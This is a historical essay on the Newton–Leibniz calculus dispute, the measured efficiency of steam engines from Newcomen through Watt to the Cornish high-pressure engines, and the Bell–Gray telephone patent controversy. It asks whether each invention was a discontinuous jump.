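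The two men exchanged letters in 1676 through Henry Oldenburg, the Royal Society's secretary. Newton's first letter reached Leibniz in Paris on 24 August. It contained the binomial theorem, which expands powers such as (1 + x)^½ into series, and many examples, but nothing about fluxions. Leibniz replied three days later. Wallis later printed Newton's letter with a dispatch date a month too early, which made it look as though Leibniz had studied it for weeks before replying.

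In October 1676 Leibniz spent about a week in London, where Collins let him read Newton's *De analysi*. In notes that survive, Leibniz copied the passages on series but left out those on infinitely small quantities, presumably because he already had his own method for these.

Newton's second letter, nineteen pages long, did not arrive until the following July. He hid his central idea in it as an anagram beginning "6accdæ13eff", which counted the letters in a Latin sentence about finding the fluxions from an equation between fluents, and vice versa. Knobloch points out that Leibniz could have learned nothing useful from the sentence even in plain Latin. Leibniz answered by describing his differentials openly.

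Newton and Leibniz stayed on friendly terms for years. In the *Principia*, his 1687 work on motion and gravity, Newton wrote that Leibniz had found a method hardly different from his own except in words and symbols. In 1693 he told Leibniz that he valued friends more than mathematical discoveries.

People other than Newton and Leibniz started the dispute over calculus. According to Kolpas's *Mathematical Treasure*, Nicolas Fatio de Duillier, a Swiss mathematician and friend of Newton, had seen one of Newton's manuscripts on fluxions in about 1691. That December he wrote to the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens that Leibniz had got the idea from Newton. In 1697 Leibniz listed the mathematicians he thought capable of solving a hard problem and left Fatio out. Fatio took offence, and in 1699 he called Leibniz the "second inventor" in print and invited readers to judge whether Leibniz had borrowed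 from Newton. *New insight into the origins of the calculus war* (Palomo, 2021) traces the quarrel back further, to letters between Leibniz and Huygens.

In a paper dated 1708 and printed in 1710, John Keill, a Scottish follower of Newton, wrote that Leibniz had published Newton's method under another name and with different symbols. Leibniz complained to the Royal Society. Newton, its president, set up a committee, chose the documents it would use and wrote most of its report himself. The Society received the report in 1712, printed it early in 1713 and sent free copies around Europe. Newton then published an anonymous article supporting it. He later added that second inventors deserve little or no honour, even if they made the discovery independently.

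### How independent Leibniz was

The report's main evidence was a letter on tangents that Newton wrote in 1672. Newton argued that Leibniz had received it in Paris and that any intelligent person could have learned fluxions from it. Knobloch finds that Leibniz first saw the letter in London in October 1676. Even by Newton's account, the letter went to Paris only in 1676, months after Leibniz had written the four manuscripts on his own calculus.

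Those manuscripts are much better evidence than either man's word. Leibniz, for example, claimed that he had not known the *Principia* when he wrote three papers on physics, and Sonar reports that this was false. But historians who have studied the dated manuscripts agree that he did not take his calculus from Newton. Recent debate is mostly about Leibniz's infinitely small quantities.

Leibniz came to calculus through sequences of numbers, whereas Newton had begun with moving points. The squares 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 have the differences 1, 3, 5, 7, and these add up to 16, the last square, because sums and differences undo each other. Leibniz saw that if you approximate a curve with many short straight lines, the sums become areas and the differences become slopes. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) discusses the term "convergence" for such cases, in which people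 start from different problems and reach the same result.

Leibniz had heard something of Newton's work, however. In March 1675, seven months before the first of the four manuscripts, he wrote to Oldenburg about the news that Newton had a method for finding all areas, volumes and centres of gravity. He did not know what the method was, but it is easier to look for a method when you have heard that someone else has found one.

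Leibniz's debt to Barrow is more controversial. He bought Barrow's lectures in London in 1673 and always denied that they had helped him. Two historians who studied his manuscripts, Dietrich Mahnke and Joseph Hofmann, believed that he made his discoveries without them. Yet he wrote notes in the margin of one of the last lectures sometime between 1674 and 1676.

Nauenberg compares Barrow's proof of the fundamental theorem with one that Leibniz published in 1693 and finds that the diagrams are essentially the same once you flip one over. This is good evidence that Leibniz used Barrow for the 1693 proof, but it doesn't show what he knew in 1675.

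Leibniz credited Blaise Pascal, whose work on the quarter circle he studied under Huygens's guidance. He noticed a small triangle that Pascal had drawn against the curve and realised that the same construction would work for any curve. Two of the triangle's sides became his dx and dy.

Newton had even closer ties to Barrow. He helped to prepare Barrow's lectures for the press, according to Cambridge University Library's *Footprints of the Lion* (2001), and succeeded him as professor in 1669. J. M. Child, who translated the lectures, believed that Newton had got the main idea from Barrow in conversation, and doubted that either Newton or Leibniz would have completed the calculus in his lifetime without Barrow. Other historians, including D. T. Whiteside, have judged Barrow competent but unoriginal.

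The case is strong evidence that calculus did not depend on Newton, since Leibniz produced a version without Newton's method. It is weaker evidence that calculus would have appeared when it did without Barrow, Wallis or Pascal, because Newton and Leibniz both drew on that generation of mathematicians. There was at least one other candidate to develop calculus, Gregory, who had the fundamental theorem and several important series before he died in 1675, still in his thirties.

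Newton's secrecy also contributed to the duplication. If he had let Collins print *De analysi* in 1669, Leibniz would probably have read it while learning mathematics, and might have become Newton's best follower instead of his rival.

### Whether calculus was a jump

Mathematical power has no accepted metric, so nobody can say how many years of earlier progress calculus was worth. It was almost no advance over Fermat for finding the slope of x², but it seems to have been an enormous one for the reverse problem, finding a curve from a property of its tangents. Florimond de Beaune had put a problem of this kind to René Descartes, who admitted that such problems were beyond him. Leibniz wrote in 1676 that he had solved de Beaune's problem within an hour of starting on it. But Leibniz chose this example himself, and a few striking cases are not enough to establish a trend.

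Counting the problems mathematicians could solve in each decade would not help much, because they invented many of the problems only after they had the tools. Whitty describes calculus with the historian Thomas Kuhn's phrase for energy conservation, "rapid and often disorderly emergence", and suggests studying individual theorems instead of whole theories. That would date the steps more accurately but would not measure how large they were.

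Calculus certainly affected other people's work gradually. For almost two decades after 1666, hardly anyone but Newton could use his method. Leibniz's 1684 paper was short, full of misprints and barely intelligible to his contemporaries. In 1696 Johann Bernoulli, a Swiss follower of Leibniz, challenged Europe's mathematicians to find the curve down which an object slides from one point to another in the least time, and only a handful solved it.

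The first textbook, by the Marquis de l'Hospital, appeared in the same year. Bernoulli then helped extend the rules to new kinds of quantity, as the Edward Worth Library's *Newton and Leibniz* recounts, and in the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler rebuilt mechanics on Leibniz's calculus. This looks more like a change in the rate of progress than a single leap, but without a way to measure that progress, this is only an impression.

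Notation may have affected the rate of progress. English mathematicians kept Newton's dot notation into the nineteenth century, and Sonar describes the consequences for English science as bitter, while mathematics and physics advanced quickly on the Continent. Leibniz's symbols could explain the difference, since both sides of the quarrel had the same basic mathematics. But the English had also fallen out with the Bernoullis, who were developing the subject fastest, and they might have fallen behind whichever symbols they used.

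## The measured efficiency of steam engines from Newcomen to Watt and beyond

Calculus has no accepted metric of progress, but the steam engine has a good one. The first engines pumped water out of mines, and mine owners wanted to know how much water an engine pumped per load of coal. Engineers recorded this for more than a century, so we can check how smoothly the engine improved.

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, built the first successful steam engine in 1712, more than twenty years before James Watt was born. Newcomen had predecessors too, as Nuvolari recounts in *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (2004). In 1690 Denis Papin described a cylinder in which steam raised a piston and air pressure drove it down again when the steam cooled. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump without a piston in 1698, but it could suck water up only 20 or 30 feet and push it about as far again,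 which was too little for a deep mine.

### From Newcomen's cylinder to Watt's condenser

Newcomen's engine had a rocking beam with a pump rod hanging from one end and a piston from the other. The weight of the rod pulled the piston up while steam from a boiler filled the cylinder below it. A valve then shut off the steam, and a jet of cold water inside the cylinder condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. The air above pushed the piston down, which lifted the pump rod and the water with it.

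The jet of cold water cooled the cylinder as well as the steam. Ten or twelve times a minute, fresh steam had to warm the metal again before it could fill the space. Reheating the cylinder therefore used much of the coal.

Watt, who made scientific instruments at the University of Glasgow, noticed the waste while repairing a model of a Newcomen engine. At first he tried small changes, such as a wooden cylinder and a jet with just enough water to condense the steam. Keeping the cylinder hot saved fuel, but because water boils at a lower temperature in a vacuum, some of the injected water boiled and spoiled the vacuum, and the engine lost power. Cooling the cylinder enough to prevent this wasted fuel.

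In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel. A valve let the used steam out of the cylinder into this condenser, which stayed cold while the cylinder stayed hot. He also closed the top of the cylinder and used steam instead of air to push the piston down.

Watt's first full-scale engines did not appear until 1776. They needed accurately made valves and cylinders. A cylinder-boring machine that the ironmaster John Wilkinson developed in 1774 helped greatly, but the economist F. M. Scherer thought Watt would have had at least moderate success without it.

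### Duty

Watt measured an engine's fuel efficiency by its "duty", the work it did per bushel of coal:

Duty = pounds of water raised × feet raised ÷ bushels of coal burned

An engine that burns 10 bushels to raise a million pounds of water 100 feet has a duty of 10 million foot-pounds.

To convert duty into thermal efficiency, the share of the coal's heat that becomes useful work, we need to know how much heat a bushel contains. A pound of good coal gives about 14,000 British thermal units, each worth 778 foot-pounds, so a 94-pound bushel holds roughly 1,000 million foot-pounds. Each million of duty is therefore about 0.1% efficiency. Nuvolari gives a rule of 0.15% for coal of average quality, which implies a bushel with two-thirds as much heat. But he also puts the efficiency of a Watt engine at about 2.5%, which fits 0.1% better for a duty between 20 and 26 million.

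A bushel is a measure of volume, so its weight varied. A bushel of Newcastle coal weighed 84 pounds, but in Cornwall, which burned Welsh coal, a bushel usually weighed 94. An engine moved from Newcastle to Cornwall would have gained about 12% in duty from the heavier bushel alone.

The best early measurements come from John Smeaton, an engineer who surveyed fifteen Newcomen engines around Newcastle in 1769. According to Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844), their duty averaged 5.59 million and ranged from 3.22 to 7.44 million. Smeaton then built an experimental engine at his house and varied one part at a time. He used the best proportions he found in a 1772 engine that reached 9.45 million.

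| Engines | Date | Duty (millions) | Type of result | Approximate efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen, Newcastle | 1769 | 5.6 | average of 15 engines | 0.6% |
| Newcomen, Cornwall | 1778 | 7.0 | trial of two engines | 0.7% |
| Newcomen, improved by Smeaton | 1772 | 9.5 | one new engine | 1.1% |
| Watt, early | from 1776 | 18 | typical figure for the design | 1.8% |
| Watt, established design | later | 26 | typical figure for the design | 2.6% |
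| Watt, Cornwall | 1792 | 32 and 35 | two good engines | 3.2–3.5% |
| Watt, Cornwall | 1793 | 19.6 | average of 17 engines | 2.0% |
| Cornish high-pressure | 1821 | 28 | average of reported engines | 2.8% |
| Cornish high-pressure | by 1844 | over 50 | average of reported engines | over 5% |
| Cornish high-pressure | by 1844 | over 100 | best engines | over 10% |
| Compound mill engine | 1841 | 37 | maker's price list | 3.7% |

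The percentages for the Newcastle survey and Smeaton's engine allow for the lighter bushel. The compound engine, in which steam expanded in one cylinder and then in a larger one, drove machinery in a factory. Saving fuel was harder in a factory engine than in a pumping engine because factories needed a steady motion.

Large power plants later replaced pistons with turbines, in which steam spins blades. Modern coal-fired power stations turn roughly 35% to 45% of the coal's heat into electricity, equivalent to a duty of 350 to 450 million.

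The figures for Watt's engines depend heavily on whether they describe everyday work or a good engine. Pole gives their everyday duty in Cornwall as 17 to 20 million, little more than half that of the two good engines of 1792. Smeaton's 9.45 million also describes a good engine, a new one that he had designed with great care. Watt's engine was therefore two to four times as efficient as Smeaton's, depending on which results we compare.

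### How large a jump Watt made

None of the histories cited here gives Watt's advance in years of earlier progress, so the figures below are an original calculation. Each is an engine's lead over the past trend divided by that trend's yearly progress.

The long trend runs from 1712 to 1772. It needs a duty for Newcomen's first engine, which is assumed here to be 3.22 million, equal to the worst of the Newcastle engines in 1769. Duty then rose to Smeaton's 9.45 million over sixty years, or by 0.104 million a year. At that rate the best engine of 1776 would have reached 9.87 million. Watt's early engines reached 18 million:

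(18 − 9.87) ÷ 0.104 = 78 years

The short trend includes only Smeaton's recent gains. The best Newcastle engine did 7.44 million in 1769, so duty rose by 0.67 million a year to 1772 and would have reached 12.13 million in 1776:

(18 − 12.13) ÷ 0.67 = 9 years

Both answers are smaller if duty had been rising by a steady percentage instead of a steady amount.

| Past trend | Steady amount each year | Steady percentage each year |
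|---|---|---|
| 1712 to 1772 | 78 years | 32 years |
| 1769 to 1772 | 9 years | 4 years |

The short trend probably understates Watt's advance. Its two points are three years apart, and the earlier one is the best engine in a single district, which may not have been the best in the country. Smeaton had also found the best proportions for Newcomen's design, so he could hardly have repeated the gain every few years. However well he adjusted the parts, the cylinder still had to be hot to save fuel and cold to produce power.

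The long trend's weakness is that its starting point is a guess. If the 1712 engine had a duty of 1 million, the jump shrinks from 78 years to 57, and if it had a duty of 5 million, the jump grows to 111. The size of the bushel also matters. If Watt's 18 million was for 94 pounds of coal, a fair comparison with Smeaton would reduce the 78 years to 60 and the 9 years to 6. Watt's engine was clearly ahead of the trend, but these data are too uncertain to show whether it was ahead by a few years or by most of a century.

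Mine owners in Cornwall had a similar argument about money. Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, charged them a third of the value of the coal that his engine saved compared with a Newcomen engine. The two sides used as their baseline a duty of 7.04 million, which two old engines had achieved in the 1778 trial. Pole points out that this baseline left out Smeaton's improvements, which had raised duty by 40% or 50%, and that the miners later complained about the omission.

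A Watt engine with a duty of 20 million did as much work with one bushel of coal as the old engines did with 2.8, so the royalty, a third of the coal saved, was worth about 0.6 of a bushel. If the baseline had been an engine as good as Smeaton's, with a duty of about 10 million, the same work would have taken two bushels and the royalty would have been a third of a bushel, a little over half as much.

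Duty mattered more where coal was expensive. Coal was so cheap at a coal mine that an owner had little reason to replace a simple, reliable Newcomen engine. In Cornwall, where coal came from Wales by sea, the coal saved by a more efficient engine made it worthwhile to pump many copper and tin mines by steam.

### Cornwall after Watt

Watt's patent expired in 1800, and Cornish mines stopped ordering engines from him and Boulton. The mine owners were glad to be free of the royalties but neglected their engines, and efficiency did not immediately improve. When Joel Lean, a mine manager, began inspecting the engines in 1811, one pumping engine at the Dolcoath mine had a duty of 13 million and two others had 8 million each. These figures are well below the 1793 average, so some of the later progress was recovery from neglect.

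Lean had begun his inspections for a group of mine managers who wanted a monthly report on every engine's design, working conditions and duty. *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which his family continued after his death, let engineers see which designs worked best and copy them. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes this as "collective invention", in which rival firms share technical information and each builds on what the others have learned. The economist Robert Allen introduced the term in 1983 to describe the makers of blast furnaces in Cleveland, in the north of England.

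The main technical change was high-pressure steam. In 1812 Richard Trevithick, a Cornish engineer, built an engine at the Wheal Prosper mine that resembled Watt's but used steam at much higher pressure. A valve admitted steam for only the first part of the stroke, sometimes as little as a tenth, and the steam then pushed the piston the rest of the way by expanding. This got more work out of each pound of steam. Trevithick did not patent the engine, and it became the standard Cornish design.

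Other engineers then raised the pressure, cut off the steam earlier, enlarged the boilers and reduced heat loss. Pole wrote that they did this "so gradually" that it was hard to say who had made which improvement, or when. But some steps were large. In an 1825 test at the Wheal Alfred mine, a single-cylinder engine and a compound engine by Arthur Woolf both reached about 42 million. Two years later, Samuel Grose reached more than 60 million by insulating his engine better, and he later passed 80 million.

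By Pole's figures, the duty of the best engines rose from 47 million in 1821 to more than 100 million by 1844. The gain of about 2.3 million a year was more than twenty times the yearly gain on the long trend before Watt. In percentage terms the difference is much smaller, about 3.3% a year compared with 1.8%. By either measure, growth seems to have sped up, but it slowed after the mid-1840s, and average duty slowly declined when the mining industry contracted in the following decades.

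Nuvolari suggests several reasons why sharing worked in Cornwall. No theory could yet predict how a new design would perform, so engineers had to learn from each other's trials. Investors often held shares in several mines and gained when engines improved across the whole district. The mines also hired engineers job by job, so a high published duty advertised an engineer's skill.

The engineers' use of patents supports his account. Nuvolari calculates in *Data for engineering design* that Cornwall's share of British steam-engine patents fell from 9.38% in the period up to 1812 to 0.89% between 1813 and 1852, when Cornish engines were the most efficient in the country. Woolf tried to charge royalties on his patented compound engine after returning to Cornwall in 1812, but most mines waited until the patent expired in 1818. He did not patent the improved valve he invented in 1823.

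It is harder to say how much of the gain came from sharing. The *Reporter* began within about a year of Trevithick's engine, when mining was expanding and owners were building many new engines. Coal was also expensive in Cornwall, so engineers there had a stronger reason to save fuel than those in Lancashire, where most factories kept low-pressure engines until the 1840s. The *Reporter* surely helped good designs spread, but high-pressure steam would probably have raised duty without it.

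### Whether the Cornish figures were accurate

Many engineers elsewhere did not believe the Cornish results. In 1838 G. H. Palmer argued that they broke the laws of nature. He calculated that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, using the mistaken theory that heat is an indestructible fluid. The French engineer Sadi Carnot had explained in 1824 why steam should start as hot as possible and cool by expanding, but almost nobody had noticed his book.

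There were better reasons to doubt the reported duty. The Leans estimated the weight of the water from the size of the pumps, which were not always full. Experiments at three mines found that the true weight was 4%, 7.6% and 13.5% lower than estimated. An engineer could also improve his reported duty by shortening the piston's stroke. But the Leans counted strokes with a locked counter, and mine managers sometimes kept their own daily records to check the results.

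The historian Bridget Howard suspects that the *Reporter* began as a way to promote Woolf's engines. Nuvolari doubts that Woolf had much influence over the figures, because the tie at Wheal Alfred led Cornish mines to abandon Woolf's design, which cost more to build and maintain.

The mines' accounts also show that the savings were real. Dolcoath spent £11,179 on coal in 1811 and £4,592 in 1823, although it was running more steam engines by then. Coal had become slightly cheaper, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. The errors in the *Reporter* were too small to account for a doubling of duty.

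### The dispute over Watt's patent

Watt's 1769 patent, which Parliament extended until 1800, covered separate condensers and, as Watt interpreted it, any engine in which steam instead of air pushed the piston. This left rivals little room to improve on Newcomen's design.

In a chapter that the Mises Institute put online, the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine suggest that Watt stayed ahead through the law rather than better engineering, and ask whether this set back the industrial revolution by a decade or two. Reason's *Steam Engine Time Delay* quotes their argument that competitors waited for Watt's patent to expire before releasing their own inventions. According to Cambridge University Press's *James Watt* (2009), a post about their book, Britain added 750 horsepower of steam engines a year under the patent and 4,000 a year in the thirty years after it expired.

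The best example for critics of Watt's patent is Jonathan Hornblower, who patented a compound engine in 1781. He could not use a separate condenser without infringing Watt's patent, and when he asked Parliament to extend his own patent, Boulton and Watt opposed him and he withdrew the request. Nuvolari agrees that Watt's patent seriously harmed innovation.

The economists George Selgin and John Turner, in *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006), accuse Boldrin and Levine of distorting the history. In *Strong Steam, Weak Patents* (2011), they accept that high-pressure engines developed only after 1800 but attribute the delay to causes other than Watt's patent, including a widespread belief that such engines were too dangerous. They add that Watt's monopoly may even have hastened the development of high-pressure steam. Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the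 industrial revolution?*, uses archives to argue that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and were ultimately willing to license their technology.

The horsepower comparison is weak evidence of delay, because the use of steam would probably have grown as British industry expanded, with or without the patent. The timing of the inventions is more persuasive, since Trevithick introduced a small high-pressure engine around 1800 and Woolf patented his compound engine in 1804. But average duty in Cornwall did not rise as soon as the patent expired, as it should have if the patent had been the only obstacle.

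Hornblower's engine is also a less clear loss than it seems. In trials in 1791 it achieved duties of 14.8 and 27.2 million, about the same range as Watt's engines. Using two cylinders saves much fuel only at pressures above about 60 pounds per square inch, far higher than Hornblower used. But he had discussed high-pressure steam with the scientist Davies Gilbert in about 1785, so the patent may have delayed experiments that would have made his design worthwhile. He would still have needed stronger boilers, and Trevithick did not develop the successful Cornish boiler until about 1811.

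## The telephone and the same-day filings of 1876

Unlike the argument over how far Watt's patent held back other engineers, the argument over the telephone patent is about who made the invention. On 14 February 1876 the US Patent Office received two descriptions of a way to send speech along a wire. One came from Alexander Graham Bell, who taught speech to deaf pupils in Boston, and the other from Elisha Gray, a professional inventor of telegraph equipment in Chicago.

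### Why a telegraph could not talk

A telegraph works by switching a current on and off. When the operator presses a key, current flows down the line and an electromagnet at the other end pulls on a piece of iron until the operator releases the key.

An on-off current can carry a tune. If a singer makes a membrane vibrate 200 times a second, and the membrane closes a switch once per vibration, the distant magnet pulls 200 times a second and a listener hears a note of the same pitch. But a switch is either open or closed, so it can't transmit how loud the note was. It also loses the finer shape of the sound wave, which makes "ah" sound different from "ee" at the same pitch. To carry speech, the current has to rise and fall smoothly with the sound. Bell called this an "undulatory current".

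Physicists already knew two ways to make an electric current vary with the voice. One was induction, which Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry discovered independently in 1831, as Invention & Technology's *The Bell-Gray Controversy* recounts. Moving a wire through a magnetic field makes a current flow in the wire, and a piece of iron vibrating with the voice next to an electromagnet has a similar effect. But the voice has to supply all the signal's power, so the signal is faint.

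The other way is to vary the resistance of a circuit that contains a battery. Georg Ohm had published the rule in 1827:

Current = voltage ÷ resistance

With a 10-volt battery and a resistance of 100 ohms, the current is 0.1 amperes. If a vibrating diaphragm cuts the resistance to 80 ohms, the current rises to 0.125 amperes. Here the battery supplies the power and the voice only controls it, so the signal can be much stronger.

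In 1854 Charles Bourseul suggested in a Paris journal that a disk vibrating with the voice could open and close a circuit. Philipp Reis, a German schoolmaster, built instruments on this plan from 1861 and coined the word "telephone". He knew that the receiver had to reproduce the exact curve of the original vibrations, but admitted that vowels came through badly.

Reis came surprisingly close to a telephone that could transmit speech. According to *Who Invented the Telephone?* (Beauchamp, 2010), a tighter membrane or a small added weight was enough to keep the current flowing continuously, and with very careful handling the instrument could then transmit speech. The contacts stayed together, and changes in the pressure between them varied the resistance. Reis died in 1874 without understanding this.

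### Two searches for a better telegraph

Bell and Gray both came to the telephone while trying to improve the telegraph. Until 1872 a telegraph wire carried one message at a time. That year Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company, adopted a system that sent one message in each direction at once, which doubled the capacity of its network without new wire. Hounshell explains in *Two Paths to the Telephone* (1981) that anyone who could multiply the capacity further stood to become very rich.

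Both men thought of giving each message its own musical pitch. Several transmitters would send their tones down one wire at the same time, and each receiver would respond only to its own pitch.

Gray's work began with an accident in early 1874. His nephew was giving himself small electric shocks from a circuit connected to a zinc bathtub, and when he rubbed the tub, it hummed at the same pitch as the vibrating reed that interrupted the current. On 1 January 1875, while testing a new transmitter, Gray changed the pressure between two contacts and found he could imitate many vocal sounds. Later that year he saw two boys playing with a pair of cans joined by a taut string, and realised that a wire moving in a liquid could carry the voice electrically, as the string did mechanically.

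On 2 June 1875, Bell's assistant, Thomas Watson, plucked a steel reed on the transmitter, and Bell heard its overtones at the receiver as well as its main note. Bell reasoned that if the wire could carry overtones, it could carry a voice. A month later a pair of induction instruments transmitted vocal sounds, but no recognisable words.

Bell and Gray did not work wholly independently. Bell heard about Gray's experiments in the spring of 1874 and sped up his own, and each man suspected the other of spying.

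Bell and Gray also both had backers who wanted them to concentrate on the telegraph. Bell kept working on speech anyway, but Gray agreed with his backer. In October 1875 Gray wrote that the "talking telegraph" had no commercial value, because telegraph companies could do more business over a line by existing methods. He had a point by the companies' usual measure, messages per wire, since a conversation took up a whole line.

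### What each claimant had

Bell filed a full patent application, while Gray filed a caveat, a notice that an inventor was developing an idea and meant to apply for a patent later. Others later said they had been years ahead of both.

| Claimant | What he had | Date | Evidence that it carried speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reis | Make-and-break instruments | from 1861 | Music and some speech sounds, with poor vowels |
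| Antonio Meucci | A "speaking telegraph", then a caveat | 1849–50 by his own account; caveat 1871 | Mainly his later testimony |
| Daniel Drawbaugh | A series of instruments in his workshop | from 1866 by his own account; publicised in 1880 | Dozens of witnesses, but a failed test in 1882 |
| Gray | A caveat for a liquid transmitter | 14 February 1876 | None at the time of filing |
| Bell | A patent application, then a patent | 14 February and 7 March 1876 | A clear sentence on 10 March 1876 |

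Meucci, an Italian-born machinist living on Staten Island, said he had not followed up his caveat because a ferry explosion had left him an invalid. Drawbaugh was a mechanic in a Pennsylvania village.

Gray could still have contested Bell's application. His lawyer wrote to his backer, Samuel White, that an immediate patent application from Gray would stop Bell's patent from being issued, but advised against filing one. White told Gray to stick to the telegraph, and Gray dropped the matter.

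Bell did not yet have a working device when he received his patent, as the University of Virginia's *Bell's March 8th Resistance Experiments* points out. His notebook, which the university has put online, describes the test he made three days later. Watson sat in another room with one ear against the receiver, and Bell shouted into a new transmitter, "Mr. Watson - Come here - I want to see you."

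### Whether Bell copied Gray

That transmitter used a liquid, as Gray's did. In both designs a diaphragm moved a metal rod or needle, which changed the resistance of the liquid. For a simple column of liquid:

Resistance = resistivity × length ÷ area

Resistivity depends on the liquid. In Gray's caveat, which an online archive lists as his *Exhibit 2*, the rod almost touches a conductor at the bottom of a vessel of water. The rod's vibrations change the length of the gap. Bell's needle dipped into the water to varying depths, which changed the area of metal in contact with it. Halving the length or doubling the area halves the resistance, so the two designs have the same effect.

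Some writers, including Seth Shulman in a 2008 book, have accused Bell of stealing the idea. His patent mentions varying the resistance with a liquid, but a draft he gave an associate to take to England does not. The patent examiner, Zenas Wilber, who was in debt to one of Bell's lawyers, swore in 1886 that he had shown Gray's caveat to Bell and taken $100 from him. Bell denied this, but he had testified that he discussed the caveat with Wilber in general terms. Bell began his experiments with water on 8 March, the day after he returned from Washington.

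Wilber was a poor witness. He had sworn the opposite a few months earlier, and American Heritage's *Did Alexander Graham Bell Steal Telephone Patent?* (2008) points out that lawyers for the Pan-Electric company, which wanted to break Bell's patent, helped write his confession. The English draft differed from the American application in more than thirty other places, so it was probably just an earlier version.

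The best evidence in Bell's favour is a letter of 4 May 1875 to his backer, Gardiner Hubbard. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, it proves that Bell was already thinking about variable resistance nine months before Gray filed. Bell probably did not need Gray for the principle, but he may have tried water when he did because of Gray. Bell said the idea came from a spark-suppressing device he had tried to patent in January, but the University of Virginia's *Bell's Liquid Variable Resistor Experiments* suggests that the conversation with Wilber may have prompted him.

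American Heritage's reviewers argue that even a theft would not matter, because Bell soon went back to induction. This is a good argument about the product, since the first commercial telephones used induction. But Bell sent his first clear sentence with the liquid transmitter, and as Beauchamp notes, proof of theft would have endangered the patent.

### The Telephone Cases

The Bell company filed about 600 suits against rival telephone businesses. The Supreme Court heard several appeals together and decided them on 19 March 1888, by four votes to three. Justice Horace Gray took no part because his family owned Bell stock, nor did Justice Lamar, who had joined the Court after the arguments.

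Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote for the majority that Bell had discovered a process for transmitting speech by varying the strength of a continuous current exactly as speaking varies the density of the air. The patent therefore covered every telephone that used this process, including types Bell had not designed. An earlier Court had refused to let Samuel Morse, the telegraph inventor, claim every use of electromagnetism for writing at a distance. Waite said Bell's claim was narrower because it covered only current in a particular condition, even if no other kind of current could carry speech.

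The majority accepted that Bell had not transmitted intelligible words when he applied for his patent, but held that his description was enough if a skilled mechanic could build a working telephone from it. Waite concluded that "to follow Reis is to fail, but to follow Bell is to succeed," because Reis had described only a current that started and stopped.

The three dissenters disagreed with the majority about Drawbaugh and gave no opinion on the other issues. In *Telephone Cases*, the official report of the judgment, Justice Bradley cited more than seventy witnesses to support the claim that Drawbaugh had a variable-resistance telephone by 1869. He wrote that many of them were "plain country people" but that they could not have been mistaken about hearing words. He called Bell "original, if not first", and suspected that people found it hard to believe a village mechanic could have beaten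 an eminent scientist.

Waite relied on what Drawbaugh did afterwards. Drawbaugh had heard that somebody else had invented a telephone when he visited the Centennial Exhibition in Philadelphia in October 1876, but he took none of his own instruments and told nobody there about them. He then found investors for an electric clock and a measuring tap. When he rebuilt two of his early telephones for a three-day test in 1882, they transmitted an occasional word but no sentences. Later copies did transmit speech, but he had changed the design.

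The majority had the better case. Witnesses can correctly remember hearing a voice and still get the year wrong, and the failed test did not depend on anyone's memory. But if one judge had changed sides, Drawbaugh would have been the legal inventor of the telephone.

### How the law made one inventor

Beauchamp argues that the courts helped create the idea of a single inventor. American judges distinguished pioneer inventions from gradual improvements. The owner of a pioneer patent could control later devices that worked differently, while someone who had made one improvement among many could protect only his own version.

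Bradley had explained the rule in an 1878 railway case. He wrote that many minds usually seek the same invention and reach it in different forms, but that an inventor who is first to an idea underlying all the others' work can make them pay. Judges therefore knew that multiple discovery was common, yet the law offered a huge reward for proving that one person had come first.

Bell's lawyers sought this reward. Before the first trial, in 1879, Bell wanted to emphasise the parts of his patent about undulatory current. His lawyer, Chauncey Smith, insisted on emphasising the fifth claim instead, which covered the transmission of "vocal or other sounds". Smith prevailed, and in 1881 a Boston judge ruled that Bell had discovered "a new art".

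The law also produced extra claimants. Because American patents went to the first person to invent, a company that Bell sued could defend itself by finding an earlier inventor. A Philadelphia syndicate took up Meucci's claim, and Drawbaugh's backers formed a company with an authorised capital of $5 million. The list of telephone inventors is long partly because the patent was worth so much money.

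Publicity also helped make Bell known as the telephone's inventor. The Bell company's successor, AT&T, called its network the Bell System and had Bell open its first line from New York to Chicago in 1892. In Britain, where the courts had read his patent less broadly than in the United States, the Royal Society honoured him in 1913 for "his share in the invention".

Beauchamp makes a strong case for how Bell came to be credited with every kind of telephone, but Bell's fame was not entirely the work of lawyers. He had astonished scientists at the Centennial Exhibition two years before his company's first lawsuit, and Beauchamp himself considers him the strongest candidate for the first person to transmit intelligible speech.

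### From the first sentence to the switchboard

On the day of his success, Bell wrote to his father that telegraph wires would one day reach houses "just like water and gas" (quoted in the Library of Congress' *Today in History*). The first commercial telephones, improved induction instruments that appeared in 1877, were too faint for such household service.

Thomas Edison, working for Western Union, designed a much stronger transmitter in which the diaphragm pressed on a piece of carbon. Squeezing the carbon lowered its resistance, so a louder sound let more current through from the battery. Gray had noticed this effect when he changed the pressure between his contacts. Emile Berliner and Francis Blake also developed transmitters that depended on varying pressure.

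Western Union left the telephone business in 1879 and gave the Bell company exclusive rights to its telephone patents in return for a minority stake in telephone operations. In many other countries, telegraph systems absorbed the telephone. Beauchamp told Broadband Breakfast that Western Union's exit let the telephone develop separately from the telegraph in America.

Customers also needed a way to reach each other. Joining every pair of telephones directly takes a great many lines:

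Direct lines = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Connecting every pair of 100 customers directly takes 4,950 lines. With a switchboard, each customer needs only one line to a central exchange, where an operator connects the two callers, so 100 lines are enough. By October 1880, according to the Bell company, more than 275 American towns and cities had exchanges and more than 100,000 of its telephones were in use. The country had about 200,000 telephones in the late 1880s, mostly in city businesses.

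### What Bell and Gray duplicated

Bell and Gray came up with the same idea and, on paper, the same way to carry it out. This is good evidence that speech by wire was within reach of people working on telegraphs in 1876. It is much weaker evidence that the telephone industry would have started at about the same time without Bell. Gray saw Bell's telephone working in June 1876 and still thought its commercial value would be limited. Edison worked on the telephone partly in response to Bell's success, so his work can't show what he would have done without it.

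The size of the advance is just as hard to state. There was no earlier trend in sending intelligible speech by wire, so we cannot meaningfully measure the advance in years of past progress.

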